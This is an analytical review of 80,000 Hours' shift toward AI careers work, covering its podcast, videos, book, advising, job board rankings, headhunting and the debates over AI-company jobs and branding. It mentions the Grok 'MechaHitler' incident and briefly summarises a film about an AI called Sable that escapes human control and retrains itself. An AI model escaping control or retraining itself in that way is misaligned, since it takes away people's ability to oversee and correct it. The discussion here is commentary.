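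None of the nine appeared between late January and mid-June 2026. In late 2025, listeners commenting on an update from 80,000 Hours' podcast team were still asking for interviews with Chollet, along with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two eminent AI researchers who doubt that language models will lead to AGI. One commenter praised an interview with Toby Ord for "dumping cold water" on trends that many effective altruists take for granted, and wanted more like it.

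The show included disagreement in 2026, but mostly among people who already think advanced AI is extremely important. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes companies are likely to build something that kills everyone. Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, explained where he disagrees with "doomers". Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubted one particular danger. The episode that dealt most directly with scepticism about AI's abilities, a ten-minute piece on "the stat that misled millions", argued against that scepticism.

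The request still makes sense, although AI has improved so much since March 2025 that the sceptics' case may now be harder to make. The main dispute about timelines is whether AI will soon manage long, messy work, and a well-informed guest could still argue that it won't. Such an interview would also help anyone who has to persuade a doubtful colleague.

Several listeners who commented on the late-2025 update also found the new podcast repetitive. One had recommended the show to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since it switched to AI. A team member replied that they had already started to worry about the show being too narrow, and would take this into account in planning for 2026. But they didn't expect the show to interest EA Forum readers as much as it used to, because its purpose had changed.

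That purpose is to inform influential people who have to make choices about AI without a technical background. Another listener doubted that the plan would work, since people who don't yet think AI is important would "never listen" to a podcast about it. The staff pointed to a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people interested in reducing global catastrophic risks. Among those who said 80,000 Hours had influenced them significantly, 45% cited the podcast as an important part of that influence. This is good evidence that the podcast changed careers, but it all comes from years when the show covered a wide range of subjects, so it doesn't show whether a podcast mainly about AI will do as well.

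### More listeners, and slow interviews

The podcast's audience was growing quickly before the refocus could have had any effect. People spent about 306,000 hours on it in 2023 and 375,000 in 2024, and by June 2025 it was on course for 560,000. The team started filming its interviews in late 2024 and credits video for most of the growth. YouTube's share of listening and viewing time rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. In March 2025, when the refocus was announced, monthly listening and viewing time beat the previous record by 43%.

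The staff cautioned that YouTube viewers might be less engaged than other listeners. The number of subscribers across Spotify, YouTube and Apple Podcasts rose more slowly, from about 99,000 at the end of 2024 to 127,000 a year later.

The staff considered releasing three episodes a week to cover AI more thoroughly. They recruited two more hosts to start in spring 2026, and Qureshi was already presenting some episodes by March. The 23 items counted above average a little over one a week, and seven of them lasted about half an hour or less.

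Lengthy interviews could take months to come out. The team recorded its interview with Harms on 19 October 2025 and released it on 24 February 2026. Long's interview took about three and a half months, though Charap's took less than four weeks. Delays of several months could make a discussion of the latest models outdated, but not one about machine consciousness.

Short pieces are one way around this. Wiblin recorded the February episode on timelines straight to camera, and it came out 12 days later. In April, another short episode covered 303 pages of documents about Anthropic's Mythos model in 21 minutes. The main feed now also includes readings of some website articles, such as the June 2026 recording of Qureshi's essay on how AI could create the world's biggest problems.

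### AI in Context

In mid-2024, 80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme, after its marketing team had some success with short films about pressing problems. Messinger began running the programme in February 2025. On 9 July, the team launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context, presented by Aric Floyd, with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* scenario.

The film had nearly two million views within a week and 5.1 million by the time of the review. The channel already had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the organisation's main channel. If viewers watched for only ten minutes on average, their viewing time came to 850,000 hours, more than twice what people spent on the podcast in all of 2024. The ten-minute average is a guess, but the estimate helps explain why video has become so prominent in the organisation's plans.

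A second film, released on 2 October 2025, covered an incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The film had over three million views by early 2026. The incident was a sensible subject for a general audience because it had already happened, so viewers didn't need to accept any forecast to see that a company had lost control of its product.

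The third film, from March 2026, is a 40-minute retelling of a story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The story is about an AI called Sable that escapes human control.

80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* (2026) lists how the staff changed Sable, the book's AI, for their film. In the book, Sable thinks in strings of numbers, and a single mind can spread across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the film, it thinks in text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself, which makes it closer to a more capable version of current AI. The team wanted to show that a dangerous scenario needn't depend on a major breakthrough in AI design.

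Publishing the changes was good practice, since few viewers will compare the film with the book. But a story that uses familiar technology is easier to believe, even though the familiarity doesn't make extinction more likely. In his interview, Shah, a safety researcher, disputes some of the pessimism, but most people who watch a popular film on YouTube won't go on to listen to a podcast of nearly three hours.

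All three films are about AI, as Bowerman had expected in April 2025. The programme aims to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk, and get people to take action. When the review came out, the team hadn't yet decided how to measure any of these. The view counts show that many people were willing to hear the argument, which is a necessary first step.

### The career guide in bookshops

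Penguin Random House published Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* on 26 May 2026. The staff agreed to the book in 2024, before the refocus, and it is the most general of their recent work. Much of it is about ordinary questions, such as whether to follow your passion, how to make a career plan and how much a higher salary affects happiness.

The biggest additions to the book are two chapters on AI. One covers its effects on the job market and which skills will be most valuable, and the other explains why the staff think it is the most pressing issue facing society. 80,000 Hours uses softer language for prospective buyers. Its page about the book says only that the world's most pressing problems might involve AI "as much as climate change". Most buyers will want help with their own careers, so this may keep more of them reading until they reach the argument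 about risk. It also leaves them less prepared for a book whose author considers AI far more important than climate change.

In Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* (2026), Shayna Korol asked Todd mainly about AI and jobs, which Todd said was the first thing on people's minds. Todd advised making shorter-term plans because the world may be much less predictable in ten years, and said starting medical school now seemed "a lot more risky" than 10 or 20 years ago. Todd was more sceptical than most technologists that AI would soon cause mass unemployment, and thought managing AI agents would become more valuable as the agents improved.

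Fourteen months after the announcement, Korol introduced 80,000 Hours as an organisation that helps people work on problems including AI safety, biosecurity, global health and animal welfare. It still had a reputation as a broad adviser even though its strategy had narrowed, which should help it reach people who would never read a book about AI. Some of them will arrive expecting up-to-date advice on global health and find a profile that the staff no longer plan to develop.

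Other outlets emphasised different parts of the book. *Publishers Weekly* praised its research and practical tips, and mentioned AI and pandemics among the problems a reader might choose. In May 2026, the economist Russ Roberts interviewed Todd for a podcast published by the Hoover Institution (2026). They discussed whether Jeff Bezos has lived a worthy life and why most people won't give away a tenth of their income. By contrast, the host of the AI podcast Cognitive Revolution emphasised AI in the episode *Your Biggest Lever*, calling the guide "fully re-written for the modern AI moment". He thought few sources of information would have prepared people better for the present situation.

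*Finding your passion and altruism*, a review on the blog Thing of Things, called the new guide "significantly more AI-forward" and said it urged readers towards careers that make sense if transformative AI arrives within a decade. The review recommended the guide above all to people who already expect transformative AI before 2035 and feel scared or unsure what to do. It also described chapter 8, on preparing for a future with AI, as useful even for readers with no interest in altruism.

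## What changed in its advising, job board and headhunting?

Serving an extra reader takes 80,000 Hours almost no extra resources, but an hour an adviser spends with one person can't be spent with anyone else. According to its May 2026 strategy, staff choose whom to help by asking whether helping a given person would do more for the organisation's mission than the next best use of their own time. People with little interest in AI are still eligible, but each of them has to look more promising than the applicant whose place they would take.

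Advising, the job board and headhunting now form one career services team, which had 12 of 80,000 Hours' 50 staff in early 2026, by the organisation's own count. The refocus changed their priorities less than it changed the podcast's, since advising and headhunting already leaned towards AI. Their methods changed more than their priorities, as staff gave much of the routine work to AI models and advisers began to seek out promising people as well as waiting for them to apply.

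Imagine two people who try all three services in 2024 and again in 2026. Ruth is a vet set on improving the lives of farmed animals. Daniel is a civil servant who wants to work on AI policy.

### Who gets an advising call?

Advisers were turning away most applicants well before the refocus, as 80,000 Hours' figures make clear.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
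| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

The last column is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, because some calls were probably with people who had applied the year before. But applications grew about tenfold in four years while calls grew less than fivefold, so advisers would have had to become more selective even without a new strategy.

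In April 2025, Bowerman expected little change in whom the advisers spoke to, since they already favoured people interested in AI. In a comment under 80,000 Hours' announcement, Bowerman quoted Huon Porteous, whom the organisation later picked to lead the advising team. Porteous said the advisers would still talk to people considering any of the top problems, including animal welfare, and still had useful advice on those careers, but would apply a higher bar to anyone who wasn't mainly interested in AI. They would continue to refer promising applicants to other services or contacts when they lacked expertise in a field.

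Porteous didn't say how much higher the bar would be. In 2024 there was about one call for every seven applications, and Ruth's chances were probably worse, because an interest in AI helped other applicants. In 2026 she needs an even stronger application. If she gets a call, her adviser can help with general questions, such as whether to retrain. But the adviser will probably know less each year about careers in animal welfare, because 80,000 Hours has almost stopped researching them.

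It is hard to tell how far the number of calls fell. In its mid-2025 review, 80,000 Hours says that raising the bar reduced calls by about 20%, but also that advisers hold around 1,400 calls a year and expect to keep this up in 2025. A 20% cut from the 2024 total would leave only about 1,050. Both statements could be true if the cut applied only to applicants and advisers invited about 350 other people, though that would be a lot of invitations for a team that had only just started sending them. In early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter. That would come to 1,200 over a year, which is between the two earlier figures.

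The refocus was only one reason the advising team accepted fewer people. Its managers also cited a lack of staff, which was the team's main obstacle to growth. Hiring has been slow. The team put candidates through three multi-day assessments in late 2025, and by early March 2026 it had signed up one new adviser. In May, Koehler advertised for more, and said each would have 10 to 12 calls a week. At Hoskin's estimate of two and a quarter hours per advisee, advising would take 22 to 27 hours, leaving the rest of the week for work such as evaluating the programme's impact or finding people to advise.

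Seeking out people to advise has changed the service more than raising the bar has. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours planned "active outreach" to people who seemed promising for relevant jobs, and by mid-2025 advisers were offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. This favours Daniel, who already knows how government works and could change jobs within months. An adviser who expects AGI within a few years has good reason to contact him before he thinks of applying. In 2024 he would probably have had to apply like everyone else, as Ruth still has to.

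A commenter called Jason described a range of approaches to career advice, from client-centred counselling to recruiting for a cause. Jason thought 80,000 Hours had never been close to the counselling end, and rightly so. But the announcement seemed to Jason to move it from something like a doctor and patient deciding together towards filling the jobs it considered most valuable. Outreach fits that move towards recruiting, because counsellors usually wait for clients to come to them. Advisers can still be open-minded during a call, but outreach means 80,000 Hours has already chosen many of the people they speak to.

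In late 2025, the team also launched a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get career advice. A chatbot could eventually be a cheap way to keep serving the thousands of applicants a year who never speak to an adviser, including people like Ruth. It wouldn't fully replace a call, in which an adviser can also introduce someone to people in their field.

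### How does a job get onto the board?

Ruth and Daniel can both use the job board without applying for access. Its staff regularly check the vacancy pages of a list of organisations, and also hear about jobs from experts, colleagues and the public. A job qualifies if it could help someone contribute to solving one of 80,000 Hours' key problems, or build the skills, connections and credentials to do so later. According to 80,000 Hours' guide to the board, the staff usually spend less than a minute on each job at an organisation they know. They take longer over unfamiliar employers and doubtful cases, and sometimes ask an outside expert.

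Reviewing the 5,498 vacancies listed on the job board in 2024 would have taken about 92 hours at a minute each, or a little over two working weeks. Even if the staff looked at several jobs for each one they listed, most of the work must be in finding jobs and judging the borderline ones. Conor Barnes, who works on the board, wrote in the comments under 80,000 Hours' announcement of the refocus that much of the time spent on those two tasks would move to AI safety.

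Barnes counted biosecurity, nuclear security and EA community work as relevant to the new focus, but not global health, animal welfare or climate change. The job board still lists the top jobs in the last three fields because they could benefit from talented people who are a good fit. Barnes was still "excited" to share such jobs when they were easy to find.

To make them easy to find, the staff planned to automate more of the selection and rely on outside evaluators. Barnes named GiveWell and Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start new charities. This should work fairly well for established groups and for new ones that come through such a programme. It will work badly for small charities that no evaluator has examined. Bowerman acknowledged that coverage might get worse in areas without good evaluators. Climate change may be one such area, since Barnes mentioned evaluators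 only for global health and animal welfare.

For Ruth, the biggest change to the board is in which jobs it leaves out. She will probably still find a vacancy at a large animal charity, but she may miss one at a three-person group trying something new, where an extra vet might make more difference. 80,000 Hours warns users that it may miss new organisations and jobs in fields it knows less well, and that a job's absence from the board isn't evidence against it. It also links to specialist boards, including one for animal welfare.

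80,000 Hours staff now highlight some jobs on the job board, after asking experts which ones matter most, and by August 2026 users could choose to see only those jobs. The page that lists employers used to feature the top organisations in each problem area. Since 2025 it has strongly favoured organisations with promising opportunities to help AGI go well, including some in biosecurity.

The staff also rate jobs and use the ratings to decide what appears near the top. 80,000 Hours publishes its formulas. In the order called "Recent Ranked", each job gets a score:

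score = 1000 × (rating + 1) ÷ (working days since publication)^1.8

A job's score falls as it gets older, at a rate set by an exponent of 1.8. Suppose staff rate one job at 9 and another at 1, and the job rated 1 has been up for five working days. The job rated 9 will rank above it until the higher-rated job is about 12 working days old. A second order, called "Ranked", uses an exponent of 1.1, which gives the rating more weight, so the higher-rated job stays ahead until it is about 21 working days old. Users can also sort by date or deadline.

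Ratings matter most to people who browse the whole board. If AI jobs tend to get high ratings, Ruth will have to scroll further to reach the jobs she wants unless she filters for her cause. In late 2025 the team tested other ranking methods, and 80,000 Hours reported that the existing one performed best, but it didn't say how it measured performance. If it used clicks, the result may be a poor guide to which method does the most good, because people may not click most on the jobs where they would do the most good.

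The job board team missed its target for clicks in the same quarter because it had worked instead on a user portal, which recommends jobs to each user and tracks their applications. By August 2026, the board's front page included the prompt "get opportunities matched to your background" and a tab for personalised chat. Matching could help Ruth as much as Daniel if the board still lists enough jobs in her field.

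The staff warn that the number of jobs on the board in each field fluctuates and doesn't indicate how important they consider that field. But they publish all the listings in a spreadsheet, so an outsider who saved a copy every few months could measure how far the mix had shifted towards AI.

### How do the headhunters find people?

The headhunting service is for employers, so Ruth and Daniel may never hear of it. A hiring manager describes a job, and the headhunters send back a list of people who might suit it. Unlike commercial headhunters, as of mid-2025 they didn't pitch jobs to candidates or help employers assess them. They work for organisations in AI safety and governance, and for some in biosecurity and other fields that support this work. Ruth gained nothing from the service in 2024 and won't now unless her interests change.

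Before 2025, a staff member needed two to five hours to prepare each list of candidates. In late April 2025, 80,000 Hours launched an automated version. The hiring manager fills in a form, a language model generates a list, and a person checks it, which can take as little as five minutes, and sends it within one or two working days. The team completed 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than twice its previous record of 47. It could comfortably have delivered 10 to 20 lists a week, but was now limited mainly by the number of high-impact jobs.

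The staff called the quality of the automated lists a big uncertainty. Counting names wouldn't have resolved it, because a longer list doesn't necessarily contain better candidates. The team sent out 3,960 names in 2024, up from 1,416 in 2023, but the average list also grew from about 14 names to 31. The team began to count "strong new leads" instead, meaning people a hiring manager contacted after learning of them from the list. This is a better test because it excludes people the manager already knew.

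By early 2026, the team had partly reversed course. 80,000 Hours said it was moving its effort from fully automated searches to human searches that use AI, because a few excellent searches for the top organisations seemed more valuable than many good ones. It also expected the human searches to teach it how to improve the automated tool. The decision makes sense if, as the staff believe, a small share of people and jobs account for much of the impact. A slightly better candidate for the most important job could then be worth more than a dozen extra lists of candidates for ordinary jobs. The team had cut back its searches in late 2025 to concentrate on hiring, but still recorded 647 strong new leads.

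In August 2026, Lucia De Santis described the combined method in a recruitment post for 80,000 Hours. An AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people and produces a first list, which a headhunter refines. In the previous quarter the team had run 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers had contacted about three times as many of the suggested people as in a typical quarter.

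A headhunter typically works on five or more searches a week, so each can take up to about eight hours. A search may therefore take as much human time as it did before automation, although headhunters now spend some of that time talking to the hiring manager. The team has probably used most of the time it saved through automation to improve its searches.

The team planned to hire up to two more headhunters and a specialist who would run some searches but mainly improve the method by testing AI models, studying which searches had worked and interviewing hiring managers. It also wanted someone to run the candidate database, which De Santis called the biggest constraint on headhunting. Roughly half the people who got the jobs had never been in it, so better searches of the database would not have found them. The new lead would look for more candidates, partly through fellowships and allied organisations,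 collect better information about them, and set standards for using their data responsibly.

Daniel's chance of appearing on a list therefore depends first on whether 80,000 Hours knows about him. In 2024 a headhunter might have thought of him after a colleague mentioned him. In 2026 the AI system can match him with every suitable job, but only if he is in the database and his record is complete enough to show what he can do.

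### Should it send people to AI companies?

Some of the jobs Daniel finds on the board may be at companies trying to build AGI. Critics had objected to such listings before the refocus. One complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that 80,000 Hours was handpicking jobs at these companies without warning applicants about the companies' risky behaviour. Some of the jobs seemed to involve lobbying or engineering support, with no focus on safety.

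Geoffrey Miller made a broader charge in the comments under 80,000 Hours' announcement, saying the organisation had done "a lot of harm" by encouraging bright young effective altruists to join AI companies and improve them from within. He said OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all talked about the risks and hired people from the movement, then carried on at top speed. In his view, the recruits had become "ethical window-dressing" that made the companies look safer than they were. He thought there had perhaps been some hope ten years earlier that such people could restrain the industry, but he no longer saw any. Koehler's reply discussed whether AGI could go well but didn't address the jobs at AI companies.

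In another exchange, Miller claimed to see dozens of jobs at AI companies on the board, including some in lobbying and in developing more capable AI. Barnes asked which ones Miller meant, because the board's policy is not to list "capabilities" jobs at the leading companies. Barnes accepted that the staff make mistakes, and welcomed reports of jobs that were about safety in name only. Miller replied that all these judgements assume superintelligent AI can be controlled. If it can't, Miller argued, every safety job at these companies gives the public false comfort, however well the staff choose which to list.

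The policy had become stricter over time. Staff once defended listing some jobs unrelated to safety, arguing that working at an AI company could be the best next step for some readers. After damaging news stories about OpenAI, they limited the OpenAI jobs they listed to information security and direct safety work. This addresses part of the earlier complaint, but not Miller's view that the safety jobs are themselves the problem.

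In its guide to the job board, 80,000 Hours says that listing a job means its staff endorse the job, not the employer. They think it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". But a harmful organisation can have other jobs that do good directly, let someone improve the organisation, or teach skills for later. The staff say such a job could be worth taking if it seems significantly better than a person's other options. They want it to be clearly better because the work might corrupt the person's values or signal support for what the organisation does.

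Another commenter thought the job board's slogan gave a different impression. It describes the jobs as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career", so readers will assume that doing one of them well does good. Barnes accepted that standard. The staff wouldn't list a job they considered harmful in the hope that a conscientious person would do less damage, or one that someone would have to do badly to help. In August 2026, the board had the same slogan, and only people who opened the guide would see the warnings about employers.

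Under the policy, 80,000 Hours judges jobs one at a time, while Miller's charge concerns their combined effect. A single safety researcher may do useful work and add almost nothing to a company's reputation, but several hundred may help persuade politicians that the company has the problem under control. The guide mentions this risk only as something for each applicant to consider, but 80,000 Hours influences many applicants at once and is better placed to weigh it.

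Whether the cost outweighs the benefit depends on what the companies would do without these people. If they would build the same systems at the same speed with less testing, the safety staff are probably worth having. If a lack of safety staff would frighten governments into stepping in, Miller may be right. Recent events give each side some support. In a late-2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez said OpenAI had paused its biggest training project after finding that its Astra model was alarmingly good at hacking. Testing inside the company had evidently mattered. But OpenAI then released Astra, although its tests couldn't prove that the model was safe.

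Criticism of these ties now extends beyond careers advice to effective altruism as a whole. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that people in the movement are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. A careers service that has sent people to those companies for years is an obvious example of such ties.

Some of 80,000 Hours' advice has moved closer to its critics' views. In late 2026, Wiblin asked everyone at the leading AI companies to reconsider whether their job was their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it wasn't. He thought helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before, the companies needed less and less help with purely commercial work, and some people could now do more good outside them.

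But Wiblin still thinks staff can influence AI companies from within. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he called for more of them to speak up, arguing that pressure from employees, journalists and campaigners had achieved a lot for how little effort had gone into it. Many employees want to do the right thing, and the companies compete so fiercely for talent that they have to look like the good guys. Miller could cite the same competition as the reason the companies hire people who care about safety.

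Two of the scandals that prompted the article also show the limits of speaking up. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on evidence that Wiblin considered weak at best, and Google DeepMind had been getting staff to sign contracts that barred them for life from criticising anything Google does. If Daniel joined an AI company, he might have to give up the freedom to warn people about it. Wiblin also recommended work that would let him keep that freedom, such as investigating the companies' misconduct or explaining the facts to journalists and politicians.

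## Should it have kept a broad service under its own name?

The highest-scoring comment under 80,000 Hours' announcement came from Rockwell, who found the new direction valuable and exciting but wanted 80,000 Hours to remain a broad careers adviser and a new organisation with a different name to take on the AI work. Someone can hold that view and still agree with the staff about timelines and which problem comes first. People in AI safety were divided. Ben Plaut, a researcher in the field, had misgivings about the change, while Chris Leong was "extremely glad to see this shift".

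### How many people came through 80,000 Hours?

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism, up from about 20% in 2014 and 2015. Personal contacts came next, at 45%. In its own review, 80,000 Hours also reported that 34% of respondents named it among the largest influences on their ability to have a positive impact, second only to personal connections.

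Many of the 59% who said 80,000 Hours helped them get involved in effective altruism might have joined without it. Respondents could tick as many factors as they liked, and those who ticked any chose 3.7 on average. When they had to pick the one place where they first heard of effective altruism, only 16% chose 80,000 Hours. The sample also leans towards its users, because 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the 59% to 53% and the 16% to 11.5%, though 80,000 Hours is still well ahead of every other factor that helped people get involved.

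About half of those who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours found it without any active promotion, for instance by searching for ethical careers. A new organisation can't quickly copy a site that strangers find by themselves, which is a reason to keep the broad service. But the old pages should keep attracting such people for some time after the staff stop adding to them. One of the survey's organisers guessed that the number first hearing of the movement this way would fall by less than 30% by the next survey. Koehler expected the organisation's contribution to the movement's growth to shrink "at least slightly", and had already dropped a planned update to its article on building effective altruism.

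Zach Groff's figure, that about 30% of effective altruists wouldn't have joined a movement that neglected their top cause, comes from a smaller survey. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported the answers to a supplement that about 600 people took between December 2023 and January 2024, though not all answered every question. Respondents considered whether they would have joined if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most when they got involved. Some 31.5% thought they would more likely have stayed out, and 57% thought they would at least probably have joined anyway.

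So Groff's "would not" is slightly too strong. The 31.5% also includes people who came for AI, whom the refocus wouldn't put off, and the question was about a whole movement neglecting a cause, not one organisation. But a newcomer whose first contact is 80,000 Hours may not know that anyone else in the movement works on malaria. Most respondents also said the movement's ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes. This eases the concern somewhat, because 80,000 Hours' career guide still teaches those ideas, but only if newcomers read the guide before deciding the site isn't for them.

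The staff didn't regard recruiting for effective altruism as their job. Bowerman wrote that their purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, and NickLaing answered that, whatever the purpose, 80,000 Hours played an enormous role in bringing people in. Koehler said that growing the movement had not been an organisational target in the previous five years, but that the staff sometimes used their effect on its growth as a proxy for their total impact. If they count new members as a benefit, they should count the loss of them as a drawback of the refocus.

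### A new name for the AI work

Rockwell asked for "even a lean version" of the old service under the old name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, name recognition and high search rankings, and Rockwell thought smaller projects couldn't replace these in the short term. Håkon Harnes also suggested a separate brand for AI careers, partly because a single site would mix old pages about many causes with new ones about AI, which might confuse visitors. Harnes also worried about people who start with a more intuitive cause, such as global health, and only later take an interest in AI.

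Romain Barbe had taken that route. Barbe was looking for ways to do good through work, and 80,000 Hours was the only site that ranked well and focused on impact. A site specifically about AI would have put Barbe off. Barbe later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave more to AI than to any other cause in 2024, managed the French translation of the career guide and co-founded a group that expected to raise money for AI jobs. Earlier EA Surveys suggest that this path is common, since around 60% of longtermists used to put a different cause first. But many of them changed their minds when AI risk still seemed remote. As Chana Messinger pointed out, AI is now everywhere, so fewer people may need another cause to lead them to it.

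Barbe reached a different conclusion from Rockwell. Barbe was happy for the staff to put most of their effort into AI as long as they kept the general branding, because newcomers see the home page, not how the staff spend their time.

Cody Fenwick replied to Rockwell that the staff had "definitely grappled with" the idea of a separate website and might still build one. But Fenwick said they would then have to decide what to do with their time, their connections and their existing site, which they thought failed to convey how urgent AI was. Koehler told Harnes that creating a new organisation would take a lot of work when the change was urgent. Simon Newstead, another commenter, argued that if the existing site had the traffic and the reputation, and time was short, changing it would be quicker than spending years building another.

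Newstead and Rockwell both relied on the fact that a name like 80,000 Hours is hard to build. The harder it is to build, the more either service would gain from having it, so the name's value isn't a reason to give it to one service rather than the other.

Rebecca Herbst proposed the reverse, that 80,000 Hours spin out its work on other causes. Fenwick said they had considered this, but that no part of the organisation had a separate focus that they could split off. This is a good reason not to divide the staff, since the same advisers and writers had covered everything, but a weaker reason not to share the material. Ula Zarosa suggested that 80,000 Hours might be happy to share its code and content with a broader service, and nobody from 80,000 Hours took this up in the thread.

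The most serious difficulty with Rockwell's plan is finding people to run the old service. According to calebp, the staff had increasingly wanted to concentrate on AI for a while. If most of the senior people had left to do that elsewhere, a very different organisation would have been operating under the familiar name. Calebp thought it much better to change what 80,000 Hours did. A lean, broad service could still have hired people who believed in it, but it would have had to regain some of the public's trust.

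In March 2025, Koehler leaned weakly towards changing the existing site, and floated "10,000 Hours?" as a name for a second one. Koehler also told Barbe that 80,000 Hours planned to keep its "cause-neutral (& cause-opinionated)" branding and would try out different framings on users. By late 2026, 80,000 Hours was close to what Barbe wanted, with a general careers site whose new work was nearly all about AI.

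80,000 Hours gave a new name only to its YouTube channel, AI in Context. The channel's quick growth somewhat weakens the claim that a new brand would have taken too long to build. But YouTube often recommends channels to people who haven't heard of them, and a new careers website would probably have gained readers more slowly.

Keeping the old brand has a drawback that Barbe didn't mention. The commenter david_reinstein worried that people would think 80,000 Hours was still handling careers advice in global health, and that this would discourage other organisations from entering the field. The worry seems reasonable, since journalists were still describing 80,000 Hours as a broad adviser in May 2026.

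### Which gap could someone else fill sooner?

Two days after the announcement, Jakob Lohmar posted a comment under it with what he called a simple argument against the decision. Jason replied there with an argument of the same form that reaches the opposite conclusion.

| Step | Lohmar | Jason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one EA organisation should give career advice across causes | At least one should focus on career advice about AI risk, and do it well now |
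| 2 | If so, it should be 80,000 Hours | If so, it should be 80,000 Hours, which can do this sooner than anyone else |
| 3 | So 80,000 Hours should advise across causes | So 80,000 Hours should focus on AI |

Someone could easily accept the first two steps of both arguments and would then have to choose between them. Jason thought the choice depended on which gap would do more harm over the next one to three years, and which one another organisation could fill more easily. Lohmar called this a good reply, but thought 80,000 Hours' history and brand made it especially well suited to the broad role.

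Being well suited to a role isn't enough reason to take it, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose that over three years 80,000 Hours would do 12 units of good as a broad adviser and 10 as an AI adviser, while a newcomer would do 6 as a broad adviser and 3 as an AI adviser. If 80,000 Hours takes the broad role and the newcomer takes AI, they achieve 15 units in total. If they swap, they achieve 16. In this example, 80,000 Hours should concentrate on AI even though it is better at broad advice, because working on AI instead of broad advice would lose 2 units for 80,000 Hours but 3 for the newcomer.

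But if nobody takes over the broad role, the swap achieves only 10, and 80,000 Hours should have kept that role. The case for the refocus therefore depends partly on what other organisations do. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already gave advice on other causes, though both were far smaller.

Jason wasn't too worried, because careers advice isn't a natural monopoly. He thought the EA Forum and university groups come close to being one, so their organizers have a special duty to share them with every cause. This distinction works well for advising calls and job boards, since several can exist side by side, but less well for search results, where only one site can come first. Barbe's experience suggests that, without 80,000 Hours, a person searching in those years would have found very little about impact.

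The answer also depends on AGI timelines, even among people who agree that AI is the top priority. If AGI arrives around 2030, an AI careers service that becomes good in 2029 will have missed most of its chance to help, while a global health service that takes as long to grow can carry on afterwards. If AGI is decades away, a new AI service would have had time to develop, and 80,000 Hours had much less reason to give up its established broad one.

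Agustín Covarrubias had been very concerned that the larger EA organisations would react too slowly to AI, and thought the change suited 80,000 Hours' strengths. An existing team with a large audience can move faster than a new one. But speed doesn't explain why other organisations got so little warning. Jason would have liked more lead time, and Messinger said 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. 80,000 Hours could have given a few months' public notice without delaying any of the work on AI, and other careers services would have had time to raise money and hire.

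### Whose idea of good does the advice serve?

NickLaing said that sending someone to 80,000 Hours for general advice now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch", because it saw every path as leading to AI. Before the announcement, it had at least seemed open to a range of causes. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the change was a substantial improvement because, if the staff had strong views about where their advice led, it was far better to say so than to offer "the mere appearance of openness".

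Jason, who had contrasted counselling with recruiting for a cause, thought Nanda had skipped a step. Advisers have to decide how far to follow a client's aims and how far to influence them before it makes sense to ask whether they are being open about it. Most therapists keep their own views in the background, and nobody calls that dishonest. Nanda's argument therefore shows only that recruiters should admit to recruiting, which leaves open whether a careers adviser should become one.

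Advisers who are privately convinced that AI matters most would find it hard to stay neutral for long, and their clients would probably notice. Calebp thought it important for the organisation's public image to match what its staff were excited about. For those staff, open advocacy may well have been more honest than trying to be neutral. A neutral service would have needed people with more varied views.

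The staff have only partly followed the argument from candour. In September 2026 the site still listed global health and climate change among its "core problems", with no indication that the staff had stopped writing about them. By Nanda's reasoning, the pages on those problems should have a plain notice at the top.

Larks defended the decision as a good use of cause neutrality. Lohmar accepted this and said that, "in the important sense", 80,000 Hours was still neutral. But neutrality in how the staff chose AI leaves open how they should treat a reader who has looked at the same evidence and chosen another cause.

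This was Plaut's main concern. Plaut asked the staff whether they aimed to help people do the most good by those people's own definition or by the organisation's. Plaut thought the second aim could be right in this case, but that it might harm the community. Plaut also suspected that most effective altruists didn't put AGI far ahead of everything else, and asked why the staff differed from them. Nobody replied to Plaut in the thread.

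The survey results support Plaut's suspicion. On average, the people Jamie E and Moss surveyed would have given 30% of the movement's resources to global health, 23% to AI risk and 19% to farmed animals. But they answered more than a year before the announcement, and AI had caught up with global health as the top-rated cause by the 2024 EA Survey.

80,000 Hours' stated aim of doing the most good "for others" answers part of Plaut's question, since a careers service with that aim was never going to put the client's wishes first. An adviser who follows AI closely can also reasonably tell a client that AGI may be nearer than the client thinks, but expertise can't show that the client cares too much about farmed animals and too little about people who don't exist yet. A large part of the case for ranking AI first depends on that sort of value judgement.

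Plaut also found it odd that a few dozen staff could make a decision likely to shift the whole movement. Jason proposed that people stop treating 80,000 Hours as one of the movement's general organisations and stop reading the community's priorities into its statements. Experienced members can do that, but a student who has just found the site doesn't know there is a wider community with different priorities.

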